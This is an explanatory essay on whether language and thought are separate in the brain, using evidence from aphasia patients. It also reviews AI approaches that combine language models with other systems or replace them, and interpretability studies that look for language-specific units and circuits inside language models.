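Much of human thinking relies on brain networks other than the language network. The multiple demand network responds to many kinds of difficult tasks, including logic, mathematics, physical reasoning and reading computer code. It responds even when the problem is given in words, as in a prompt to a language model. The theory of mind network responds when people work out what is in someone else's mind, whether or not the task uses language. It is also more active for jokes, sarcasm and indirect requests, where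 the listener has to infer what the speaker intends. So understanding an ordinary conversation uses the language network together with several others.

The division between language and other thought is not complete. Ivanova and colleagues showed volunteers line drawings of one character doing something to another, such as a police officer arresting a criminal, or the criminal arresting the officer. The volunteers judged either whether the event was plausible or, as a control, which way the drawing was moving across the screen. In the 21 people whose data the researchers kept, the language network responded more during the plausibility task than during the control task, although the drawings contained no words. It responded even more strongly to sentences about the same events.

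However, a scan that shows activity in a brain area doesn't prove that the task needs that area. The volunteers might have been describing the drawings to themselves. To find out whether people can understand such scenes without the language network, researchers have to test someone who has lost it.

### Thinking after language is lost

Global aphasia is a loss of the ability to speak and understand language after brain damage, usually from a stroke. Ivanova and colleagues tested two men with global aphasia, S.A. and P.R., aged 68 and 70, who had lost most of the tissue where the language network normally lies. Both men did two tasks with the drawings from the scanning study. In one, they judged whether the event shown was plausible. In the other, they judged whether a sentence under the drawing matched it, which depends on knowing, for example, who arrested whom.

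| Test | S.A. | P.R. | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming pictures aloud | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 | |
| Matching a spoken word to a picture | 60 of 66 | 61 of 66 | 16.5 by guessing |
| Matching a sentence to a drawing | 60.8% | 46.4% | 98.3% for healthy people their age |
| Judging whether a drawn event is plausible | 91.0% | 84.6% | 95.7% for healthy people their age |
| Raven's Coloured Matrices (completing visual patterns) | 36 of 36 | 34 of 36 | |
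| Raven's Standard Matrices (a harder version) | 53 of 60 | 36 of 60 | |

Both tasks used the same drawings, so the men's trouble with the sentences cannot have come from trouble seeing or interpreting the pictures. P.R. performed at chance when matching sentences to drawings, yet he judged most of the events correctly without sentences. He could tell who was doing what to whom, a distinction that linguists have often treated as belonging specifically to grammar.

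S.A. scored within the normal range for healthy people on the plausibility task and made no mistakes on the easier reasoning test. P.R. scored well above chance but three standard deviations below the healthy average, so he had lost some ability, though far less than he had lost in language. Ivanova and colleagues also cite earlier studies of people with profound aphasia who could solve arithmetic and logic problems. Mahowald and colleagues add playing chess and reasoning about cause and effect to the list of preserved abilities.

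### When language and reasoning fail together

*Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language*, a 2021 review, describes an old opposing view, held by the neurologist Henry Head and others, that aphasia damages more than language. Head thought his patients had lost the ability to use symbols purposefully. He expected them to manage simple perceptual tasks but fail at wordless problems that required an intermediate symbol.

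Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, tested this idea on far more people than the case studies had. They first compared 37 stroke patients with aphasia and 23 without on two picture tasks from a standard intelligence test. Picture Arrangement, which takes reasoning, involves putting pictures in order so that they tell a story. Picture Completion, which takes less, involves identifying what is missing from a drawing, such as a number on a keypad. The patients with aphasia averaged 35% on Picture Arrangement and those without averaged 61%, a difference that was significant after the researchers adjusted for age, schooling, time since the stroke and the size of the brain damage. On Picture Completion the averages were 49% and 69%, a difference that was no longer significant after the same adjustments.

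This first result is weak evidence that aphasia goes with a specific loss of reasoning. The gap between the two groups was almost as large on the easier task, Picture Completion (20 points), as on the harder one, Picture Arrangement (26 points). By the test's age norms, 13.5% of the patients with aphasia were significantly impaired at Picture Arrangement and 18.9% at Picture Completion, the opposite of what a specific loss of reasoning would produce. Baldo and colleagues noticed the gap on the easier task and added a face-matching test, on which the two groups scored about the same (81% and 84%).

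Their second comparison is more convincing. They gave 81 stroke patients, 46 of them with aphasia, a card-sorting test in which patients must work out the sorting rule while the examiner says only "correct" or "incorrect" and keeps changing the rule without warning. Those with aphasia completed 2.6 of 6 rules on average, and those without completed 4.4. Patients who understood speech better tended to complete more rules, with a correlation of 0.46. Of the seven patients with the worst comprehension, who had Wernicke's aphasia or a related type, six completed one rule and one completed none, so most of them had evidently understood what to do.

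Baldo and colleagues suspect that these patients had lost inner speech, the silent talking many people do while working on a problem. Experiments on healthy people support this idea. Volunteers tend to do worse on problems while repeating nonsense syllables, but tapping out a rhythm disturbs them much less. However, people differ in how much they rely on inner speech. In one study that Baldo and colleagues cite, it helped European Americans with nonverbal reasoning but could hinder East Asian Americans.

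They also respond to the case studies, arguing that most patients who reason well despite severe aphasia have lost grammar but still understand single words. A better test would be someone who has lost both. S.A. and P.R., whose results came out six years later, still understood single words. Both matched over 90% of spoken words to the right picture, although neither could reliably use the grammar of a simple sentence. Their cases are good evidence that a person can reason without grammar or speech, but weaker evidence that a person can reason without any language.

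### What one patient can show, and what eighty can

The two sets of results are compatible because whether something usually helps is a different question from whether it is necessary. Most people do long division worse without pencil and paper, so in a large group, those with less paper would get fewer problems right. But one woman who reliably gets the answers in her head is enough to show that paper isn't necessary, even though it helps most people.

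In the same way, S.A.'s perfect score on the easier reasoning test shows that an adult can solve such problems without most of his language. The correlation across 81 patients suggests that language usually helps with harder problems, or that something else damages both abilities. Baldo and colleagues write that language supports reasoning, but that they do not consider it indispensable. Their data include a possible exception, a patient with Wernicke's aphasia who scored 70% on Picture Arrangement. They class that score as moderately impaired, but it is above the average of the patients without aphasia.

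A correlation between language and reasoning problems after a stroke can mislead, because strokes destroy whatever tissue lies in their way. If reasoning areas sit next to language areas, a large stroke will often damage both, and language will seem to support reasoning even if it doesn't. In the first comparison, the damage averaged 136 cubic centimetres in patients with aphasia and 32 in the others. The researchers adjusted for the size of the damage, but two lesions of equal size can destroy different brain areas. They accept that separate but overlapping networks could explain part of their result.

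A single patient may be unusual, or his brain may have reorganised. S.A. had been ill for more than 22 years when Ivanova and colleagues tested him. Arbib and Cuccio (2026), in *The body in language, the language beyond the body*, point out that the remaining parts of a damaged brain can sometimes take over the functions of the lost ones. This could explain how S.A. came to understand the drawings, but his grammar did not recover in that time.

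Mahowald and colleagues also cannot dismiss the correlations, because they rely on a correlation across patients themselves. Their evidence that reasoning depends on the multiple demand network includes studies in which patients with more damage there scored lower on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Those studies have the advantage of measuring damage to a particular region, while Baldo and colleagues mostly compare one test score with another.

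The studies make it likely that adults can do a good deal of reasoning without language and that many of them reason better with it. Language can therefore be called a module in the weak sense that it can fail separately, but not in the stronger sense that the rest of thought never uses it.

### Language while the mind is growing

S.A. fell ill at about 45 and P.R. at about 55, so each had already used language for decades. Even a perfect reasoning score after the illness could not show that either man would have learned to reason without language. Leivada and colleagues raise this objection to Mahowald and colleagues, arguing that adults may use different brain systems for language and thought even if the two did not develop separately. A child might need language to acquire an ability that the adult can later use without it.

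Baldo and colleagues describe a woman, given the pseudonym Chelsea, whose case is close to a test of this. She was severely deaf from birth, and nobody in her rural family used sign language with her. She was first exposed to language at 32, when she got hearing aids. She learned many words but hardly any grammar, and produced sentences such as "They are buy the grapes." Her brain scans were normal.

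Chelsea, who grew up without language, scored in the average range or above at copying block patterns, solving jigsaw puzzles and finding the missing part of a drawing, but she was consistently impaired at arranging pictures into a story. On Raven's Coloured Matrices, she solved every item that only required completing a visual pattern, but just 20% of those that required her to work out how several things were related. S.A., who lost language in middle age, had scored 36 out of 36 on the same test, and so could do the kind of reasoning that Chelsea mostly could not.

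The contrast is striking, but it rests on two people who differed in many other ways. Chelsea, for example, had no schooling before she was 32. Baldo and colleagues reply that a lack of schooling should have lowered all her scores, but I am not sure it would have, since school probably gives more practice with abstract sequences than with jigsaws. Chelsea's case also counts against any claim that thought as a whole depends on language, because she did household chores and looked after her younger siblings before she had any language.

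Arbib and Cuccio go further than Leivada and colleagues and deny that the human language system is a separate module. They argue that a child acquires language while dealing with people and objects, and that the brain's circuits are too interconnected for the learning to stay within one part. When someone says "Get the pen", the listener has to understand the words, find the pen by sight and guide her hand to it. Yet they also accept that, as a first approximation, language can be separated from the systems for practical action. Their disagreement with Fedorenko's group is therefore smaller than it sounds, because abilities that develop together and work together can still fail separately in an adult.

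Mahowald and colleagues agree with much of the developmental argument. They note that babies learn new categories more easily when they hear a name for them, and that children who get access to language late also learn to reason about other people late. This evidence helps supporters of scaling more than their critics, because if words help build other abilities in a child, a network might learn more of those abilities from text than a strict separation of language and thought would suggest. But children hear words while they watch, touch and move things, so their progress doesn't show what words could do alone.

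### From brains to machines

Even if every claim about the adult brain is correct, to apply those claims to language models the sceptic must also assume that training on language produces only what the language network does. This assumption confuses two meanings of "language", the text a model is trained on and the work of the language network. The human language network cannot do sums or follow a plot, but it works with other systems that can. Training text, as supporters of scaling stress, records what all those systems produced, so predicting it is a different task from the one the language network performs.

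Mahowald and colleagues accept this too, and do not claim that functional competence is out of reach. Formal competence arrived early, and larger models then gained other abilities. GPT-3 could do some arithmetic that the smaller GPT-2 could not, which suggests that models learn more than language from text. In 2024 Mahowald and colleagues still cited models' weakness at multiplying large numbers. Models have since won olympiad medals, which shows that a model can do more than the language network does. But those models had much further training, so their medals do not show that predicting text was enough.

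A specialised part of the mind need not have had its own design, although people sometimes assume it must. Reading is a counterexample. Skilled readers have a small area on the underside of the left side of the brain that responds strongly to written words. Damage to it can leave a person able to speak, and even to write, but barely able to read what they have written. This area is therefore a module by the test of separate breakdown. But writing is only about 5,000 years old, and for most of that time few people could read, so evolution cannot have prepared an area for it. The area becomes specialised as each person learns to read.

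Finding a specialised part in an adult brain therefore doesn't show whether it evolved or was learned. Specialised parts may also emerge in networks during training, and researchers have begun to look for them inside language models. Mahowald and colleagues accept that a system without such parts could behave just as well, although they think building them in is probably the safest way to get humanlike use of language.

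The reading area is weaker evidence for scaling than it first seems. It appears in roughly the same place in most readers, probably because the tissue there was already good at telling small shapes apart and had connections to the language areas. Learning to read therefore adapted a brain that already had a good deal of structure. A new language model starts with far less structure and is pre-trained only to predict text. The example shows that learning can produce a specialised part, but not whether predicting text can produce the parts needed for planning or for understanding other people.

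The sceptics' argument does show that good language does not guarantee good thought. Aphasia shows that thought can survive without language, but the worry about chatbots is the reverse, that they have language without thought. Semantic dementia is a closer parallel. Patients can go on talking after they have lost ordinary knowledge, such as the usual colour of a pumpkin, and they fail questions about it even when the questions use pictures. A person can therefore keep much of their language after losing knowledge that their words once expressed, and there is no guarantee that a machine will acquire the two together.

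Researchers therefore have to test each ability separately, and bad reasoning does not count against a model of human language, since the brain's language network can't reason either. Mahowald and colleagues give an example of the kind of mistake models have made: "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown." Both sentences would pass a test of grammar, but together they would fail a test of situation tracking, because Arthur has no dog for "the dog" to refer to.

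## The case for joining language models to other systems, or replacing them

A developer who wants a machine to recognize that Arthur has no dog can keep training the network until the mistakes stop. She can also have a separate program track the situation and use the network only to read the sentences and phrase the answers. Or, if she decides that predicting text was a bad place to start, she can build something else.

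Critics of scaling often recommend both joining language models to other systems and replacing them, but the two proposals rest on different diagnoses. Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, and Gary Marcus think a language model should be one component among several. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until November 2025, and Rich Sutton think it is the wrong foundation. Evidence for joining can count against replacing. If a language model does much better with a reasoning program attached, that suggests the model was worth keeping.

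### A language model as translator

*Language Is Not All You Need* (Tenenbaum, 2026) argues that thinking comes first and language extends it. Infants and mice have no language, yet they model their surroundings, predict what their actions will do and choose between them. A mouse does this with a brain about a thousand times smaller than ours and without learning from text. Tenenbaum therefore thinks the AI industry has things backwards when it treats language as the source of thinking and everything else as a tool. A supporter of scaling could answer that the mouse's brain is the product of a very long period of evolution, and that pre-training does a similar job for a network.

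Tenenbaum also points to language models' uneven results. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 got full marks in a hard contest for high-school students but under 75% in one for third and fourth graders. OpenAI has released stronger models since, so this example may be out of date.

His alternative builds on a method from Wong, Grand and colleagues (2023), in *From Word Models to World Models*. They use a language model only to translate sentences into code, and leave the reasoning to an inference engine, a program that calculates what follows from given facts. Their simplest example concerns a tug-of-war tournament and works like this:

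1. A researcher writes a world model, here a short program that generates imaginary tournaments. It draws each player's strength at random from a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, makes some players lazier than others, and lets the team that pulls harder win.
2. The language model reads this program and a handful of sample translations, then turns each new sentence into code. "Josh won against Lio" becomes a condition, which every tournament must satisfy. "How strong is Josh?" becomes a query.
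3. The engine generates many tournaments, throws away those that break a condition, and reads the answer from the rest.

In a version simple enough to work out by hand, 25% of players are weak (strength 30), 50% are average (50) and 25% are strong (70). Nobody is lazy, the stronger player always wins, and equal players each win half the time. A friend says "Josh beat Lio" and "Josh beat Alex".

If Josh is strong, he beats every weak or average opponent and half of the strong ones, so his chance in each match is 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.875. If he is average, it is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and if he is weak, it is 0.125. His chance of winning twice is the square of each number. Out of 1,000 imaginary tournaments, the engine keeps these:

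| Josh is | Tournaments at the start | Tournaments in which he wins both matches | Updated belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 250 | 250 × 0.875² ≈ 191 | 60% |
| Average | 500 | 500 × 0.5² = 125 | 39% |
| Weak | 250 | 250 × 0.125² ≈ 4 | 1% |

The two sentences raise the probability that Josh is strong from 25% to 60%, and his expected strength from 50 to about 62. The same 320 tournaments also give Josh's chance of beating a newcomer called Gabe, which is 0.60 × 0.875 + 0.39 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.125, or about 72%. Gabe's chance of winning is therefore about 28%. Wong and colleagues got 23.9% for Gabe in the fuller version, where Josh had also beaten Lio and Alex together.

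Suppose that Gabe then wins. If the friend has said that Josh often slacks off, the engine raises its estimate of Gabe's strength only a little, because laziness may explain the upset. If Josh is rarely lazy, it raises the estimate much more. Both conclusions follow from the world model, without anyone having written a rule about upsets. The answers are consistent with each other because they all come from the same set of tournaments.

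Translating a sentence into code can lose part of its meaning. "Even working as a team, Lio and Alex still could not beat Josh" suggests that the two cooperated well, but the code records only that they lost. And an engine can reason only about what its world model contains, so this one could not account for a muddy field.

Tenenbaum and three colleagues later compared the method's judgements with people's. Participants read descriptions of stacks of red and yellow blocks on a table and judged whether mostly red or mostly yellow blocks would fall off if somebody bumped it. A language model turned each description into a simulated table, and a physics program simulated the bump. Tenenbaum reports that the system predicted people's judgements almost as well as an earlier model had predicted the judgements of people looking at pictures. He contrasts this with a January 2025 study in which models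 trained on images and text matched people poorly on whether a tower of blocks would stand. The contrast is only suggestive, because that study asked different questions and used models that are now old.

### Building a model of each new situation

Tenenbaum admits that in all these successes, scientists had written at least part of the world model by hand. People can think about a new question, such as whether a sick friend will finish a race, without anyone writing a model for them. The cognitive scientist Tyler Brooke-Wilson has suggested that the mind builds a small model for each new problem, containing only what seems relevant, and discards it afterwards. He and his colleagues call this a model synthesis architecture.

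*Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype. If told that Ness, a tug-of-war player, has just had an energy drink, the language model first translates this remark and the questions into code, using names that are not yet defined, such as "took energy drink". It then writes down relevant background knowledge in plain English, for example that a drink affects the match in which a player takes it, and lists which quantities depend on which. At these stages it produces several candidates, scores them and keeps the best. Next it writes a program that defines all the names. One such program multiplied a player's pulling strength by 1.3 after an energy drink. Finally, the inference engine runs the program as before.

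The researchers tested the prototype in three experiments. Participants read about tournaments in tug-of-war, canoe racing or biathlon and answered eight questions on each, about the athletes' strength, their effort or accuracy in a given match, and future results. They gave five guesses per question so that the researchers could also measure their uncertainty. The 78 people in the first experiment got a detailed explanation of how each sport worked, while the 80 in the second had to fill in most of it from their own knowledge. In the third, 20 people also had to take account of remarks that other participants had made up, such as a claim that a player had pulled a muscle in the first match. For comparison, the researchers put the same questions to the language model, Llama-3.1-70B, on its own, with and without written reasoning.

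The prototype's answers resembled people's about as closely as two halves of the participants' answers resembled each other. The language model alone was generally further from people, with the widest gap in the third experiment, which used the invented remarks, and little difference in biathlon. The language model tended to give too much weight to surprising results. When a fast runner lost once to a slower one, it sometimes reversed its ranking of the two despite the rest of the evidence.

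These experiments measured how close the answers were to human judgements, which is the right measure for a scientist who wants a model of the mind. But similar answers don't show that people run programs in their heads. People's guesses also clustered on particular values, while the prototype's answers were spread more smoothly. Tenenbaum says the main open question is whether the brain works this way.

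The researchers also helped the prototype by giving its language model finished programs for the other two sports before it wrote one for the third. The model could not interpret remarks such as "Kai was fast until he rolled his ankle in match 4" until the researchers gave it an example of how to represent the order of events.

The choice of comparison model matters even more. Llama-3.1-70B dates from 2024, and Wong and colleagues did not test any newer models trained to reason at length. They expect such models to do better on their own and also to write better programs as part of the prototype, but they don't know which effect would be larger. The experiments therefore show that one older model gained from being joined to another system, but not whether the best current models would.

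### Marcus's case for symbols

Marcus makes a more general argument for hybrid systems, which combine neural networks with symbols and explicit rules. He has argued since 1998 that neural networks often make mistakes on cases unlike those in their training. According to R&D World, he said in an October 2025 lecture that the mind has parts that work in different ways, and that predicting sequences is just one of the things it does.

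Symbols are attractive because a rule written in them applies to every case that fits it, however unfamiliar. In an example from Wong and colleagues, Charlie has two children, Avery and Blake, and a grandchild, Dana. A listener who hears that Blake has two children may suspect that Blake is Dana's parent, but if Dana is an only child, Blake can't be. A program that represents parents and children as symbols draws this conclusion for any names, even ones nobody has used before. A network trained on examples may do so too, but its developers have to test it to find out.

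Marcus's favourite AI system is AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins and other biological molecules. It is highly specialised and useful to biologists. But it is a neural network that learned from data, so it is better evidence for specialised systems than for symbolic methods. Marcus adds that perhaps we don't need AGI right now. That may be sensible, but a collection of excellent specialised systems would not reproduce the human mind unless something coordinated them.

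Sutton wrote to Marcus, praising his long fight against the claims made for language models and telling him "You were never alone, Gary". They agree about the limits of language models but hardly agree on how to address them, because Sutton argued in "The Bitter Lesson" against building human ideas about thought into machines.

### Predicting a state instead of words or pixels

LeCun agrees that language models are useful, especially for writing code, but he told *Wired* that they are "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all" (reprinted in The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*). He thinks intelligence begins with acting in the physical world, and that a machine needs to learn how that world works mainly by watching it.

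A network can be trained to predict the next frame of a video, as language models predict the next token, but most of the detail in a video is both unpredictable and unimportant. If a hand pushes a cup across a table beside a rainy window, a network that predicts pixels is penalized for every misplaced raindrop. LeCun's 2022 proposal, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), instead predicts a compressed description of the scene, which can keep the position of the cup and leave out the rain.

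For a robot, the method has two main parts. An encoder, E, turns what the camera sees into a vector. A predictor, P, takes this vector and an action, and outputs a guess at the next vector. Training compares the guess with the encoder's vector for what the camera actually saw next. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026), which applies the method to robot skills, gives the quantity to minimise, in slightly simplified notation, as:

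‖P(E(now), action) − E(next)‖² + λR

The first term is the squared distance between the predicted and the actual vector. If training minimized only this term, the encoder could give every scene the same vector, which would make every prediction perfect but the vectors useless. R is a penalty that prevents this collapse, and λ sets its weight.

Once trained, the system can plan without having to draw the future or describe it in words. It encodes a picture of the goal, tries different sequences of actions in the predictor, and looks for the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal.

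Meta's V-JEPA 2 is the best-known test of the idea. According to *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, the model was trained on more than a million hours of internet video, and its developers then used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to train a version that takes account of actions. This version could control robot arms without rewards or task-specific training. *V-JEPA 2* (2025), the developers' report, describes robots grasping and moving objects in new environments. This is impressive for so little robot data, but the developers gave the robots the subgoals, so the system did not have to break a longer job into steps, which is a large part of what people mean by planning.

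Its successors have become simpler and faster, but not much more successful. *UniJEPA* (2026) compares itself with three related systems, among them DINO-WM, which LeCun co-wrote in 2024, and *LeWorldModel* (2026), which learns its encoder and predictor together from raw pixels. The figures come from UniJEPA's developers:

| System | Planning success | Relative planning speed | Settings to tune in the training formula |
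|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM (2024) | 74.6% | 12× | 3 |
| V-JEPA 2 (2025) | 71.2% | 8× | 6 |
| LeWorldModel (2026) | 68.9% | 48× | 1 |
| UniJEPA (2026) | 75.8% | 44× | 1 |

Speed matters for a robot, which has to act while the cup is still moving. But a gain of 1.2 points over a 2024 system is small. Methods for handling uncertainty are also at an early stage. A cup at the edge of a table may or may not fall, so a planner should consider both futures. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a review of world models, one version of JEPA does this, but researchers have so far checked it only in theory and in toy experiments.

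JEPA has not replaced language models in systems that handle language. V-JEPA 2's developers connected its encoder to a language model to answer questions about videos. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) describes one robot system that adds JEPA-style prediction to a network already trained on images and text, and another whose predictor starts from Qwen, a family of language models. LeCun's architecture could therefore work well with a language model, even if he is wrong that it should be the foundation.

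LeCun left Meta to develop the idea at his own company, AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* noted that AMI Labs had no product or research results at the time. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said it was starting with fundamental research and could not release a product in three months, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. In September, ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), summarising a TechCrunch article, named AMI Labs among the companies that reveal little about their progress. Outsiders therefore have to judge the idea mainly by published research such as V-JEPA 2.

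### Learning from experience

Sutton would have machines learn from what they do instead of training them on human text. In April 2025 he and David Silver, who led the development of DeepMind's game-playing programs, proposed an "Era of Experience". As The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* summarises it, agents would act, observe the consequences and keep adapting for months or years. They would use world models to predict the effects of their actions.

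Developers already use reinforcement learning on language models, but as a finishing stage for a network that has learned from human text. Sutton wants experience to do most of the teaching. One method for this, which he and Andrew Barto described mathematically in the 1980s, is temporal difference learning. The agent keeps an estimate of how well things will turn out from each situation and corrects it as events unfold:

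new estimate = old estimate + *α* × (reward + estimate for the next situation − old estimate)

Suppose that a program estimates its chance of winning a game from some position at 50%. After it moves and its opponent replies, it estimates its chance at 70%. The game isn't over, so there is no reward yet, but the first estimate was evidently too low. If *α*, the learning rate, is 0.1, the program raises its estimate for the earlier position to 0.5 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.7 − 0.5) = 0.52, without being told the right answer. Transformer points out that the brain's dopamine system uses the same method, which gives some reason to think that Sutton's approach works as people do, as well as performing well.

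Silver's AlphaZero, the most famous success of learning from experience, reached a superhuman level at chess and Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. Board games suit this method because they have exact rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play millions of them quickly. The method is harder to apply to a skill like comforting a friend, which has no agreed score and which nobody can practise a million times.

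Outside games, learning from experience can be slow. Transformer contrasts the 50 hours of supervised driving that Florida requires of a learner with the more than 200 million miles that Waymo's self-driving system has covered on roads, plus billions more in simulation. The comparison is not quite fair, because the learner has already had sixteen years of seeing and moving, but it does show that learning by doing is not enough to make a machine learn as fast as people do.

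AlphaZero's independence from human examples is an advantage for building a machine that surpasses people. It is less clearly an advantage for reproducing human cognition, since people learn much of what they know from others. Tenenbaum also stresses this learning from others and credits language for it. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton considers language models roughly a quarter of intelligence, and he has founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

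Silver has also founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion without an established product, as Exame's *Quem é David Silver* (2026) reported in April. In September, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company had hired veterans of DeepMind and other firms. The investment shows that investors value Silver's record, but it is not evidence that his method works outside games.

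### The reply from the scaling side

Supporters of scaling can point out that general learning has often outperformed hand-designed structure, as Sutton himself observed. This is most a problem for Marcus and Tenenbaum, who want to decide in advance that a mind should contain symbols or an inference engine. It is only a weak objection to LeCun, whose networks learn from video what to represent, and it doesn't apply to Sutton's own proposal.

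Tenenbaum's partial answer is that his group's system writes a small program for the problem at hand and then discards it, whereas the failed programs of the past contained large stores of rules that experts had typed in. The researchers supply only a very general programming language and method of inference, but they still had to intervene when the prototype was given a problem involving a rolled ankle.

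The inference engine also has a scaling problem. In the worked example, 32% of the imaginary tournaments agreed with both of the friend's statements. If each new fact rules out half of the remaining tournaments, ten facts leave about one in 1,000, and twenty leave about one in a million. Wong and colleagues already had to halve the number of samples in their third experiment to save time. They chose the simplest method, and faster ones exist, but people deal with far more than twenty facts in an ordinary day.

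The alternatives have also succeeded on much narrower tasks: sports and blocks for Tenenbaum's group, moving objects for V-JEPA 2, and board games for AlphaZero. A single language model can discuss all of these and also draft a tenancy agreement. Tenenbaum accepts that his approach is much less developed, but he thinks it is ready for larger experiments, which would need only a tiny fraction of the money now going into scaling. Only such experiments can show whether it works on a wider range of tasks.

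OpenAI's Greg Brockman has a more practical reason to prefer a single model. He says that two separate lines of technology are hard to sustain when computing power is limited, and R&D World reports that OpenAI pulled back from Sora, its video generator, partly because it belonged to a separate line. Because this argument rests on limited computing power, it could be right even if the human mind is thoroughly modular.

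Language models may also be taking over part of Tenenbaum's design. He expects coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code to help researchers write in a day cognitive models that used to take weeks. A language model that can do this might also write and run small world models of its own when it needs them to answer a question. Tenenbaum would then be right about the structure that good reasoning needs, but supporters of scaling could say that nobody had to design it, though someone would still have to give the model a computer to run the programs on.

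## Whether the inside of a language model resembles the parts of a mind

Training might produce a reasoning part in a standard language model, even though nobody designs one into it. Researchers can look for one by recording the activity of any unit in the network and switching that unit off, which neuroscientists can't do with a healthy person's brain.

If general training produces specialised parts on its own, the fact that the mind has such parts is no longer much reason to expect a larger network to fall short. If training produces none, a model that behaves like a person probably does so by other means. Recent studies have found a good deal of specialisation, but their results differ on how separate the parts are, and a specialised part may still work quite differently from its human counterpart.

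### How researchers look for parts

The simplest method is adapted from the localiser used in brain scanning. Researchers identify the units that respond more to sentences than to strings of nonwords. They disable those units, usually by setting their output to zero, and test which abilities get worse. Since any damage might do some harm, they also disable the same number of randomly chosen units as a control.

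The weakness of this method is that it selects units by how they respond rather than by what they do. A fuel gauge responds to how much petrol a car has, but the car still runs if the gauge breaks. Similarly, a unit might respond strongly to language and have no effect on what the model writes.

Circuit tracing starts from a task instead. A circuit is a small part of the network that can do the task almost as well as the whole network can. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, test a candidate circuit with pairs of inputs that differ in one detail:

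1. They give the model "The keys on the cabinet", which should continue with "are". Its score is the probability it gives to plural verbs minus the probability it gives to singular ones.
2. They give it "The key on the cabinet", which should continue with "is", and save the signals on every connection in the network.
3. They run the first sentence again, but replace the signals outside the candidate circuit with the saved ones. If the model still prefers "are", the circuit carries the information that matters.

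They then work out what share of the model's performance the circuit preserves, which they call its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with every signal replaced) / (whole model's score − score with every signal replaced)

Suppose the whole model scores 0.9 on this sentence and −0.8 when every signal comes from the "key" sentence. A circuit that scores 0.65 then has a faithfulness of (0.65 + 0.8) / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 85%. To find a circuit, Hanna and colleagues estimate how much each connection affects the answer, then add the connections with the largest effects until the circuit's faithfulness reaches 85%.

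Two tasks that use the same part of the network should have overlapping circuits. The usual measure of overlap is the number of connections the circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 20, the overlap is 20/180, or 11%. Researchers can also test how well one task's circuit performs the other task.

### Disabling the units that respond to language

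AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, ran the localiser on 18 models, using 240 sentences and 240 strings of nonwords from brain-scanning research. They counted each number that a layer passes on as a unit. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers that each pass on 4,096 numbers, so it has 131,072 units.

In ten language models, researchers disabled the 1% of units that responded most selectively to language. Before this, every model whose output they show continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". Afterwards, a Mistral model wrote "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". The same model finished the sentence correctly when the researchers instead disabled an equal number of randomly chosen units.

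Disabling even 0.125% of the units, about 160 in a model the size of Llama-3-8B, clearly lowered scores on three standard sets of language tests. The effect size (the difference in average scores divided by their spread) was 0.8 for the selected units, which is large by convention, and 0.1 for random units. The selected units also responded more to sentences than to arithmetic or computer code, as the human language network does.

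AlKhamissi and colleagues had less success with other abilities. They looked for counterparts of two brain networks, the multiple demand network by comparing hard and easy arithmetic, and the theory of mind network by comparing stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. Disabling the units they found had the expected effect in only three of ten models for reasoning and four of ten for social understanding. The models had at most 13 billion parameters, so larger ones might have these counterparts.

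Hanna and colleagues doubt that even the language result shows a language network. A unit's output is rarely zero in normal use, so setting it to zero gives the rest of the network inputs unlike any in training. Some units also have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and a method that compares activity levels tends to select them. Models depend so heavily on these units that storing their values less precisely can ruin performance. The random control doesn't rule out this problem, because a random sample would probably contain few of these units.

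This is a serious objection, and it is strengthened by AlKhamissi and colleagues' own observation that a model without its language units can't do any task posed in words, because it can no longer interpret the input. People with severe aphasia can arrange pictures to show which abilities they still have, but these models took only text, so the experiment could not show whether the models could still reason. It therefore leaves open whether the language units count as a module under the test of separate breakdown.

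### Whether grammar and reasoning use different circuits

Hanna and colleagues traced circuits for formal and functional competence in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and no instruction training. The formal tasks included making verbs agree and giving the plural of an invented word ("one trult", "two trults"). The functional tasks included tracking which box holds an apple and naming a country's capital.

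The median overlap between circuits was 15% for two formal tasks and 11% for a formal and a functional task. If the models had a single part for language, the circuits for formal tasks would overlap much more with one another and hardly at all with those for functional tasks. The only pair with a high overlap, 43%, was naming a country's capital and naming the country a capital belongs to, which are nearly the same task.

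The two kinds of task looked more separate when Hanna and colleagues ran one task's circuit on another task. Median faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that the circuit preserved, was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional ones, but only 0.01 to 0.05 between tasks of different kinds. They trust this measure more because it gives more weight to the most important connections. Even between tasks of the same kind, though, faithfulness was far too low for a single shared circuit to account for the model's performance.

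Grammar may be more unified than these figures suggest. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) found shared units across several kinds of agreement. Those tasks are more alike than the ones Hanna and colleagues count as formal, which include both making verbs agree and knowing that a rose is a flower.

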